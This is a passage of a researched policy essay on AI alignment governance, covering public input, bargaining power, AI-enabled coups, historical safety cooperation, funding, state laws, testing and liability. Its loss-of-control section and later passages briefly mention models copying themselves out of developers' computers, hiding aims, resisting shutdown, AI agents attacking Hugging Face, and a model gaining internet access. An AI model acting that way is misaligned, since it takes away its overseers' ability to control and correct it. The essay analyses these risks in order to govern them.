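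This account explains what is wrong with training a model only to please its developer or its user, but it is less helpful for choosing a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours principles reached through fair public deliberation, and notes that governments are best placed to make laws about AI. In the police case, the government is one of the parties and might well call its own legislature the fair process.

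Agreed principles also need somebody to apply them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial part of the data developers use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. In those cases, the person labelling the data has to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this person to a judge and argues that they have too much discretion and face too little scrutiny. A company could publish principles that everybody accepts and still leave the hard decisions to contractors the public did not choose.

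### Asking the public

In 2023 researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public write the principles. They recruited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the country's adults, and asked what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's short statements on a website called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

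The software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To find statements that both groups supported, the researchers used a score that multiplies the levels of agreement:

Consensus score = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each group that agreed. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90 per cent of the large group and 20 per cent of the small one support a statement, it has a 76 per cent majority overall but scores only 0.18. A statement with 70 per cent support in each group has fewer supporters but ranks higher, with a score of 0.49. The score prevents a large group from outvoting a small one.

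The researchers turned the highest-ranking statements into a "constitution", a list of written principles for training a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful and harmless, and their political leanings were similar.

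Public input therefore need not make a model less useful. The experiment is weaker evidence that the public can settle disputes over values, because the score removes the statements that divide people most. The researchers also decided which statements to discard as irrelevant or impractical and how to merge similar ones. All the participants were Americans, although the company's models affect people in many countries. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov's broader argument that crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutions all fail to give controversial answers enough political legitimacy, or to give people enough reason to think those answers correct.

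### Bargaining over the version

Parties that cannot agree on principles may still bargain. The political scientist Stephen Krasner explained how power affects such bargains in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991). The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Theories of cooperation mostly explain how parties reach the frontier, but Krasner was interested in where on it they end up.

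Invented values for the Pentagon dispute illustrate the problem:

| Outcome | Value to the department | Value to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract with the two limits** | 5 | 8 |
| **Contract for all lawful uses** | 8 | 3 |
| **No contract** | 2 | 2 |

Both sides prefer either contract to none. Better information and more trust would help them reach a contract, but would not determine which one. Krasner argued that power usually determines the choice, and he identified three ways of using it: deciding who takes part, moving first so that others have to adapt, and changing the others' payoffs.

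The department did all three. It moved first in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. It could also replace Anthropic with another supplier. If that raised the value of having no contract with Anthropic from 2 to 6, the department would no longer accept a contract with the two limits, which is worth only 5 to it. Finally, it threatened a penalty. If the designation reduced the value of having no contract from 2 to −5 for Anthropic, a company with these payoffs would accept the department's terms, which are worth 3 to it.

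Anthropic did not give in, although it later told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Either it expected a court to remove the penalty, or it valued a contract without limits at much less than 3. In the second case the two sides weren't on a frontier. Their opposition was of the deepest kind, in which one party does not want the other's version on any terms offered.

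Weaker parties can gain when stronger ones need their cooperation. Krasner's examples included the radio spectrum, which rich countries had claimed on a first-come, first-served basis. Poorer countries won some changes because they had votes in the international body that allocates frequencies and could interfere with other countries' signals. Americans whom the military might monitor with AI had no comparable leverage over the contract. Anthropic argued for limits that would protect them, but those Americans had not chosen the company to represent them.

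### Obedience and concentrated power

Some critics think that making AI obey its owner would be dangerous even if it worked. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the case in detail. Anyone who seizes power has always needed many other people to help, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, and obeyed perfectly, a would-be dictator would need hardly anyone's consent. On this argument, an alignment technique that stops AI systems from disobeying removes a protection that everyone shares.

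The best objection to a system that can refuse its owner is that it has to follow a standard other than the owner's. If the developer sets that standard, the developer gains a veto over governments and customers. Hegseth made this complaint, which would be stronger against a developer whose models had hidden loyalties. If the system relies on its own judgement, people may be unable to correct it when that judgement is bad.

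A developer can take a middle course between complete obedience and complete independence by training a model to refuse a short, published list of acts, such as helping to cancel an election or defy a court, and otherwise to obey. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with outside checks for hidden loyalties. The rules would offer the least protection where people need it most, because a government that controls the courts can make its orders lawful, and one that holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. The objection is therefore strong against unlimited obedience, but it doesn't justify letting a developer set the limits.

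### Whether preventing loss of control escapes the problem

Aiming only to prevent loss of control might avoid these disputes. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Users, developers, governments and bystanders all have reason to prevent that, whatever else they want. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could agree because each would keep control of his own weapons.

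How far the narrow aim escapes depends on the measure:

| Measure | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|
| Keeping a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers | Who pays, and how much delay to accept |
| Testing whether a model hides its aims | Who sees the results |
| Making a model accept shutdown | Who may give the order |
| Making a model follow its operator's instructions | Who the operator is, and what limits apply |

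The first measure comes closest to serving everyone. Preventing a dangerous model from escaping makes both a protester and a police chief safer, without giving either power over the other. The last measure raises the original problem again, because "human control" includes control by a dictator.

The trade-off for someone who lives under a hostile government can be put in numbers. Suppose a technique reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, but makes the government's models more obedient and so raises this person's chance of persecution by five points. The person benefits only if

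0.01 × C > 0.05 × P, or C > 5P

where C is how bad the catastrophe would be for that person and P how bad persecution would be. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the technique may still be worth having. If it would be a costly but temporary failure of the internet, it probably isn't. Containment passes this test easily, because it reduces the first danger without adding to the second.

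## How rivals shared safety measures in earlier technologies

Companies have shared safety measures with competitors, and during the Cold War governments shared them with countries they were preparing to fight. The table compares four attempts to supply a safety measure that both sides needed.

| | Who gained | Who paid | What it revealed | How anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Locks on nuclear weapons, early 1960s** | Both superpowers and the countries between them | Each side, for its own weapons | The basic design of a lock | Nobody checked |
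| **Ban on biological weapons, 1972** | Everyone, if all sides obeyed | Countries that gave up weapons | Almost nothing | No inspections |
| **US nuclear operators' institute, 1979** | The operators and their plants' neighbours | The operators | Each plant's faults, but only within the industry | Visits by engineers from other plants |
| **Ozone treaty, 1987** | Nearly everyone, including makers of substitute chemicals | Users of the old chemicals, and rich countries on behalf of poor ones | How much each country made and traded | National reports and measurements of the air |

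### Locks for an enemy's weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s, while fitting the first of these locks to its own weapons, the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted, so a lock on a Soviet warhead protected Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a case where the leader in a technology gained by sharing some of it. They add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

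The Americans had little need to check that the Soviets used the designs. A lock protects a government from its own officers, so Soviet leaders had reason to install one whatever the Americans did. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side's best choice was already the safe one, and the Soviets lacked only the knowledge of how to build the lock.

The United States did not always share so freely. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when it helped other countries secure their nuclear weapons and when it held back. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for safer storage and transport of Russian weapons, starting with $400 million that Congress authorised in 1991. But in the 1990s the Clinton administration decided against sharing locks with China, because officials feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and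 show how American ones worked. After 2001 the Bush administration gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its arsenal but withheld the locks. Some Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

By then locks had become complex and were built deep into the warhead, so engineers could hardly explain a lock without discussing the warhead too. Ding argues that sharing technology this complex depends on trust between the two countries' technical experts. American and Russian weapons scientists had been working together since the late 1980s, while American contacts with Chinese weapons laboratories were newer and ended amid accusations of spying. But with so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust from that of politics, because Russia in the 1990s was weakened and wanted Western help, while China was rising.

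RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that later cooperation on AI may depend on contact between experts now. Such contact can lapse. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but their rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Experts from the two countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

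### Why DuPont backed limits on its own product

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halve their use, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Sunstein (2008) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent.

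The US government had a strong reason to act even if nobody else did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated what halving CFCs would be worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States acts alone | Everyone joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the United States** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Cost to the United States** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefit** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

In Olson's terms, the countries of the world were a privileged group, because at least one member gained from paying for its own cuts. The estimate is open to question because it counts skin cancers as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have had an interest in making the treaty look desirable. But even if the agency exaggerated the benefit of acting alone fifty-fold, the true benefit would still have exceeded the cost.

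European governments were more cautious, and Britain in particular was protecting the chemical company ICI. The Americans proposed a 95 per cent cut, the Europeans proposed a freeze, and they settled on a 50 per cent cut.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade before it supported international limits in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, explain what it stood to gain. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that earned little. After the United States banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s and Europe did not, American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont had identified possible substitutes but stopped funding research on them in the early 1980s, because nobody would buy them while CFCs were available. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs and to face less competition.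 Only governments could create a market for them, by restricting CFCs everywhere.

Buyers had little reason to resist the switch from CFCs. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $1, replacing them with a chemical that costs ten times as much adds less than 2 per cent to the price.

DuPont says it followed the science, and that in 1988 it committed to phasing out CFCs more than two years before governments agreed to. Its account is compatible with a commercial motive. DuPont's scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. The company had known about substitutes since the late 1970s and had still lobbied against regulation in 1980, so the prospect of selling them cannot alone explain its change of mind. After 1980, British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, and the industry came to believe that strict American rules were inevitable.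 DuPont then preferred an international rule that would also bind its European competitors.

DuPont's position resembles that of Yandle's bootleggers, but here the rule also protected the public. The profit motive did affect what form that protection took. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers rushed to sell HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less but still damage it. Officials largely ignored warnings that HCFCs might need regulating too. DuPont invested in HCFCs, while ICI moved faster to HFCs, which contain no chlorine. As a result, by the early 1990s most European governments were pressing for an earlier end to some of the transitional chemicals, while the United States was more reluctant.

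### How trade restrictions changed the incentives

DuPont's interest helps to explain American support for the treaty, but poorer countries also had to join, or production might have moved there. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) attributes much of the treaty's success to a rule that banned members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members.

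Suppose a country would save 3 by staying out, while the trade ban would cost it 10 times the members' share of the world market. It gains by joining if

10 × members' share > 3

When members make up 20 per cent of the market, the ban costs the country 2, so it stays out. At 40 per cent, the ban costs it 4, so it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes such a tipping point, after which countries had little choice but to join. Below 30 per cent, no country in this example would join because of the ban, so the treaty needed some large members that wanted it anyway. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the 1970s.

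According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the ban because other countries believed they would. A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the country making it, but members would have gained from this ban because it would have kept production from shifting to countries outside the treaty.

The treaty also gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to make cuts. From 1990, rich countries paid poorer countries' compliance costs through a fund, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. This money gave poorer countries another reason to join, in addition to avoiding the loss of customers that the trade ban imposed on countries outside the treaty.

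Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. A country that exceeded its Kyoto limit by 100 tonnes of emissions was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period needed its consent, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty, or it could miss the new limit too. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, which its government had given up on meeting.

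Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply and require large changes from them, and that solving one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, if negotiators add penalties, governments may ask for weaker obligations to avoid being penalized. Climate change was also a harder problem than ozone depletion, because emissions cuts cost more relative to their benefits and some countries expected to gain from gradual warming.

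### When one accident threatens every operator

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio. The operators there closed off the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania.

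By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They expected the public and the regulator to blame all of them for the next accident, whoever caused it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also required every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident at one plant cost more than that plant's insurance covered. Safety was a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's sense, so the best-run companies had reason to help the worst-run.

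The institute sends teams of experienced engineers, some of them from other companies, to inspect each plant and grade it. The results are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare with everyone else's, and insurers charge plants with poor grades more. Confidentiality makes operators more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how good the inspections are.

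The institute could not always make a company change. It had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the government regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987. The institute's president then criticised the company's management in a letter to its board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked better once the regulator had shown what could happen to a company that ignored its peers.

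Most of these companies had a local monopoly on electricity, so they lost no customers by telling one another about their faults. CFC producers competed with one another but still shared some safety work. Falkner reports that 13 producers from around the world set up joint programmes in 1987 and 1988 to test whether CFC substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. All of them needed this information, and it gave none an advantage. But most kept their manufacturing methods to themselves and raced to reach the market first.

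### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member, then including the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. Countries spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade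 secrets.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for such failures in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that they endanger the country inspected. Let D be the least openness that would expose a cheat and S the most that a country can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

D ≤ S

D is very high for biological weapons because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a plant can switch between them before inspectors arrive. D was low for CFCs because countries reported how many tonnes they made and traded, and anyone could check the total by measuring the air. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

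Rivals can sometimes design a check that reveals only what they have agreed to show. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. This Joint Verification Experiment helped both governments accept a treaty limiting the size of such tests. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another with sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Even with these checks, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

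### Villages, fisheries and great powers

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who managed a shared pasture, fishery or canal for decades or centuries without private ownership or government control. One example in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Turkish port of Alanya, where about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for places to fish. Each fisher moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. A fisher whose turn had come was sure to be there early and would notice anyone who had taken the place, so checking that people kept to the rotation took almost no extra effort.

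Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that users helped to write, monitors who were users or answered to them, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. This adds to Olson's account, in which large groups need compulsion or private rewards, by showing that a group can sometimes build its own system of checks and penalties. The nuclear operators' institute has several of the features Ostrom found.

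Ostrom's findings are hard to apply to great powers, even though there are few of them. In Alanya, a fisher who lost a place to a cheat could fish again the next day. A government that expects the first country with very powerful AI to dominate all others cannot safely answer a first breach with a warning. States also hide their most advanced systems, while the fishers could see one another's boats. Many of Ostrom's groups could turn to a court or government above them, which great powers cannot do. Her groups also mostly had to stop people from taking too much of something that already existed, while safety research exists only if somebody pays for it.

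In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that lessons from local resources might not carry over to global ones. They noted, among other reasons, that change was accelerating, that countries can refuse any treaty they dislike, and that there is only one planet to experiment on.

### What scientists from rival countries proposed to share

In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War prepared the way for several arms treaties.

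The Venice statement made three main recommendations:

1. An international body should bring together national AI safety authorities and make sure that countries take a minimum set of precautions, such as registering advanced models.
2. Developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines, for example by copying themselves without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
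3. Governments, companies and donors should pay for independent research into AI safety and verification, eventually spending a third as much on it as the world spends on AI research and development.

No government signed the statement. Under its first recommendation, countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards, a penalty much like the ozone treaty's. The third recommendation would need far more money than the ozone fund. If the world spent $100 billion a year on AI research and development, the target would be about $33 billion a year, more than 14 times what rich countries had paid into the ozone fund in total by July 2007.

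*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", which are research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

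Bucknall and colleagues went into more detail about what rivals could share. They and the Singapore document suggest roughly this division:

| Area | Easier to share | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Methods for confirming how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| **Protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident, and standards for guarding model weights | A company's actual security measures |
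| **Infrastructure** | Software for running safety tests | Large computing clusters, which could also train models |
| **Evaluations** | Tests for false or biased answers, and warnings about dangers found | Techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities |

The last row explains why the Singapore document lists risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, while Bucknall and colleagues judged evaluations harder to share than verification or protocols. Both are right, but about different kinds of evaluation. Telling a rival that a certain type of model can help criminals is like sharing a toxicity test. But explaining how to get the best performance out of a model can make the rival's own models more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction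 into some of their products.

RAND is more cautious and suggests the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China altogether and focus on risk-management procedures and incident reporting. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in 2026 fits that advice.

These proposals come from overlapping groups of people, so they are not independent evidence for one another. Bengio took part in the Venice meeting, helped to plan the Singapore one and co-wrote Bucknall's paper. The Singapore document cites that paper as its source for what rivals could share. Two of the paper's other co-authors work for the organisation that runs the International Dialogues. The proposals are informed judgements from people who favour cooperation, and governments have tested few of them.

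The comparison with aircraft makers also has a weakness. Boeing's 737 Max is a counterexample from aviation to the Singapore document's statement that no company or country benefits when an AI incident occurs. After two crashes killed 346 people, regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and that year Airbus delivered more than twice as many planes as Boeing. Airlines and passengers blamed Boeing, not flying in general. An accident at one AI company would hurt its rivals only if the public and governments blamed them all. That is more likely after a catastrophe than after an ordinary fault, so a company has less reason to help its rivals with everyday safety problems than with preventing catastrophes.

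### Where AI is harder

The cases suggest that rivals share a safety measure most easily when it helps its user regardless of what others do, reveals little and does not make anyone more powerful. Containment and incident reporting come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Many alignment methods do not, because they also make models more capable. American officials refused to give China warhead locks because they suspected the locks would improve its warheads, and some alignment methods would certainly improve a rival's models.

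The US government could hand over the designs of the early locks because it controlled them. Today companies own most of the useful safety methods and have shareholders and trade secrets to protect. Company ownership can help if one developer is in DuPont's position, because a developer whose models already pass demanding tests might support a rule that forces its competitors to catch up. But DuPont could sell a substitute for the chemicals the treaty restricted, at a much higher price, and its customers hardly noticed the difference. No substitute exists for a more capable model, so customers would notice if a rule delayed it.

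Researchers can share some methods without negotiations between their employers or governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists collaborate with each other more than scientists from any other two countries. Since 2017, foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers have also most often been based in China, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. If Ding is right about trust between experts, these contacts could be valuable later, even when the papers contain nothing that governments want now.

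Trade restrictions would also work differently for AI. The threat to shut countries out of the CFC market was effective because they could avoid it by joining the treaty. The American controls on chip exports aim to preserve a lead in AI, and the United States has not offered to lift them if China adopts safety measures, so the controls give China no reason to adopt such measures. Blomquist and colleagues add that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries hoping to use AI for development. The ozone treaty addressed a similar objection by giving poorer countries extra time and money.

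AI changes faster than the chemical industry did. The ozone treaty gave producers more than ten years to make their first large cut. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers the procedure for gradually tightening the limits one of the treaty's main innovations, and governments had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998. AI developers can release several generations of models in the time it takes to negotiate one amendment, so a treaty that named particular tests would soon be out of date.

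Verification may be the biggest obstacle. Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, a model leaves no trace in the air, and its weights fit on a few disks. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop verification tools together, so that both sides trust them, but they warn that one side could hide a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. They suggest building the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

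Advanced chips are the part of AI development most like CFCs, because few companies can make them and governments can count them. But CFCs did the same damage per tonne every year, whereas developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A limit on the number of chips would therefore weaken over time even if every country obeyed it.

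## Ways to fund, require and check alignment work

Governments that cannot yet check on one another can still act within their own borders. They can fund alignment research, require developers to take precautions, make them pay for the harm they cause, or send outsiders to monitor their work. Each measure puts the cost on different people, and someone always has a reason to weaken it.

### Grants from governments and donors

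In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched a research fund called the Alignment Project with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, or about $36 million. Its funders include the British and Canadian governments, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million. Most grants are for £1 million or less, and they mainly pay for research that anyone can read.

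Developers' own spending is harder to establish, because little of it is public. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) put global spending on alignment at less than $400 million a year. Fox started from an estimate that charities, industry and universities together spent at most $176 million, added $100 million for governments' AI safety institutes and left a generous margin for error. By that estimate, developers together spent less than $176 million a year, and the Alignment Project's entire fund equals about a fifth of that $176 million. Developers' alignment budgets are probably larger now, because the leading developers have grown enormously since the estimate was made in March 2025 and the incidents of 2026 gave them new reasons to spend.

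Fox proposed a much bigger fund, backed by the 11 countries that had set up AI safety institutes or promised to. Their combined GDP was about $60 trillion. If they spend 3 per cent of it on research and development, and governments provide a fifth of that, their public research budgets total $360 billion. One per cent of those budgets would be $3.6 billion, nine times Fox's upper estimate of the world's spending on alignment. Fox thinks that even a failed effort on this scale would be useful as a warning to governments that the problem might have no solution.

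Hardly anyone campaigns against research grants. The resistance comes from treasuries, each of which would rather read research that another country had paid for.

Companies that contribute to a fund may prefer projects that will improve their products. The fund can guard against this by letting people with no stake in the companies choose the projects, though applicants can still present ordinary product research as safety work. Researchers who study the newest models also need the developers' permission, and often their computing power.

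### Work that firms would have paid for anyway

A grant can also be wasted without anyone capturing it, if it pays for work a developer would have done anyway. Suppose a developer buys 10 units of work on stopping its model from deleting customers' files, because an eleventh would cost more than the business it would save. A charity then pays for 3 of the same units and publishes the results, so the developer buys only 7. Its customers are no safer than before, and the charity has in effect given the developer the price of 3 units. The charity's money improves safety only after it has paid for all 10.

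Developers that use the published results save money because they don't each have to repeat the work, but they are free to spend the savings on capabilities.

The example assumes that outsiders do the same work the developer would have done, but they often find faults that a company's staff missed. A published discovery can also make further work more worthwhile. Economists who study charities usually find that government grants replace only part of private giving.

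How much safety developers will pay for can also change. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, developers learned that an uncontrolled agent could drive away customers and invite regulation, which gave them reason to pay for more. But if visible accidents make companies and governments take safety seriously, a donor who pays to prevent small ones also reduces the pressure for stricter precautions. Total safety could then be no higher, or even lower if several small accidents would have led to a treaty before a large one happened. However, small accidents hurt people and do not reliably lead to action. Trump, for example, dismissed the danger even after the Hugging Face attack.

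Outside funding does the most good where no developer is likely to spend. A company gains little from research on verifying a treaty, because the treaty would bind the company's own country too. It also has little reason to fund research that may take years and fail, such as methods for controlling systems far more capable than today's. Before funding a project, a donor can ask whether a company would probably publish the same result within a few months.

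### State laws that make developers publish and report

A law can make developers pay for safety work themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
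|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| **Time allowed to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

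Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and it may not punish employees who warn of such dangers. RAISE imposes similar duties and creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

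These laws mainly produce information, which is a public good once a developer publishes it. They do not set a minimum level of safety for models. A developer breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but it can avoid a violation by promising little in that framework. The fines are also small relative to developers' revenue. Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 12 minutes at the rate it told investors to expect in 2026.

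Developers object to obeying different laws in different states. Koonin (2026) counts about 370 AI-related measures introduced in state legislatures this year. In June OpenAI published a plan for a national framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The plan appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A single federal law would cut compliance costs, but it would also mean that companies had to persuade only one legislature instead of fifty.

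The federal government's plans are harder to examine. On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the June order lets the government classify the tests that determine which models are covered, and the director of the National Security Agency decides. Smaller developers and makers of open models fear that the framework will entrench closed models with government approval. Outsiders cannot judge whether that fear is justified without reading the framework.

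### Testing modelled on aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic had supported SB 53 and RAISE instead of stricter laws. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Legislators could use what companies disclosed to decide what to regulate later. By June he thought it was time for stricter laws, chiefly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a serious danger to computer security.

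He proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power. They would assess whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it could automate research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

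The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If developers paid private testers of their own choosing, the most lenient testers would attract the most customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated those securities, which gave the agencies a similar reason to be lenient. A government could avoid the problem by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the testers itself.

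A developer with a model ready to sell has an interest in a quick test, because the model earns back much of its cost in the first few months. Governments could also misuse the power to block models. Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives him reason to worry, since Judge Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. If officials could also have blocked Anthropic's models, they would have had another way to punish it.

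Aviation also shows the risk of regulatory capture. Before the two 737 Max crashes, the aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. AI regulators would be tempted to rely on developers in the same way, because developers employ so many of the people who understand the models.

Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI model that gained internet access in September, for example, was still a research model. Amodei's rules on security and incident reports would address some of these dangers.

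### Liability for losses larger than the firm

Sacks preferred product liability to an approval process, and liability has advantages. The company, which knows its product best, decides how to make it safe, and officials do not have to design a new test for every new danger. Victims also receive compensation, which an approval process does not provide.

Constantin compares Sacks's preference with Europe's choice to apply strict liability to software. But the European Union uses both liability and regulation, because the AI Act also imposes duties.

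The new liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property and the loss of personal data. They must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both powers help claimants who cannot inspect a neural network.

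The rules leave gaps. Only individuals can claim, so if an AI agent wrecked a bank's systems, the bank would have to rely on other laws. A developer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market, and this defence could cover a model that escaped from a laboratory. The rules also exempt free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

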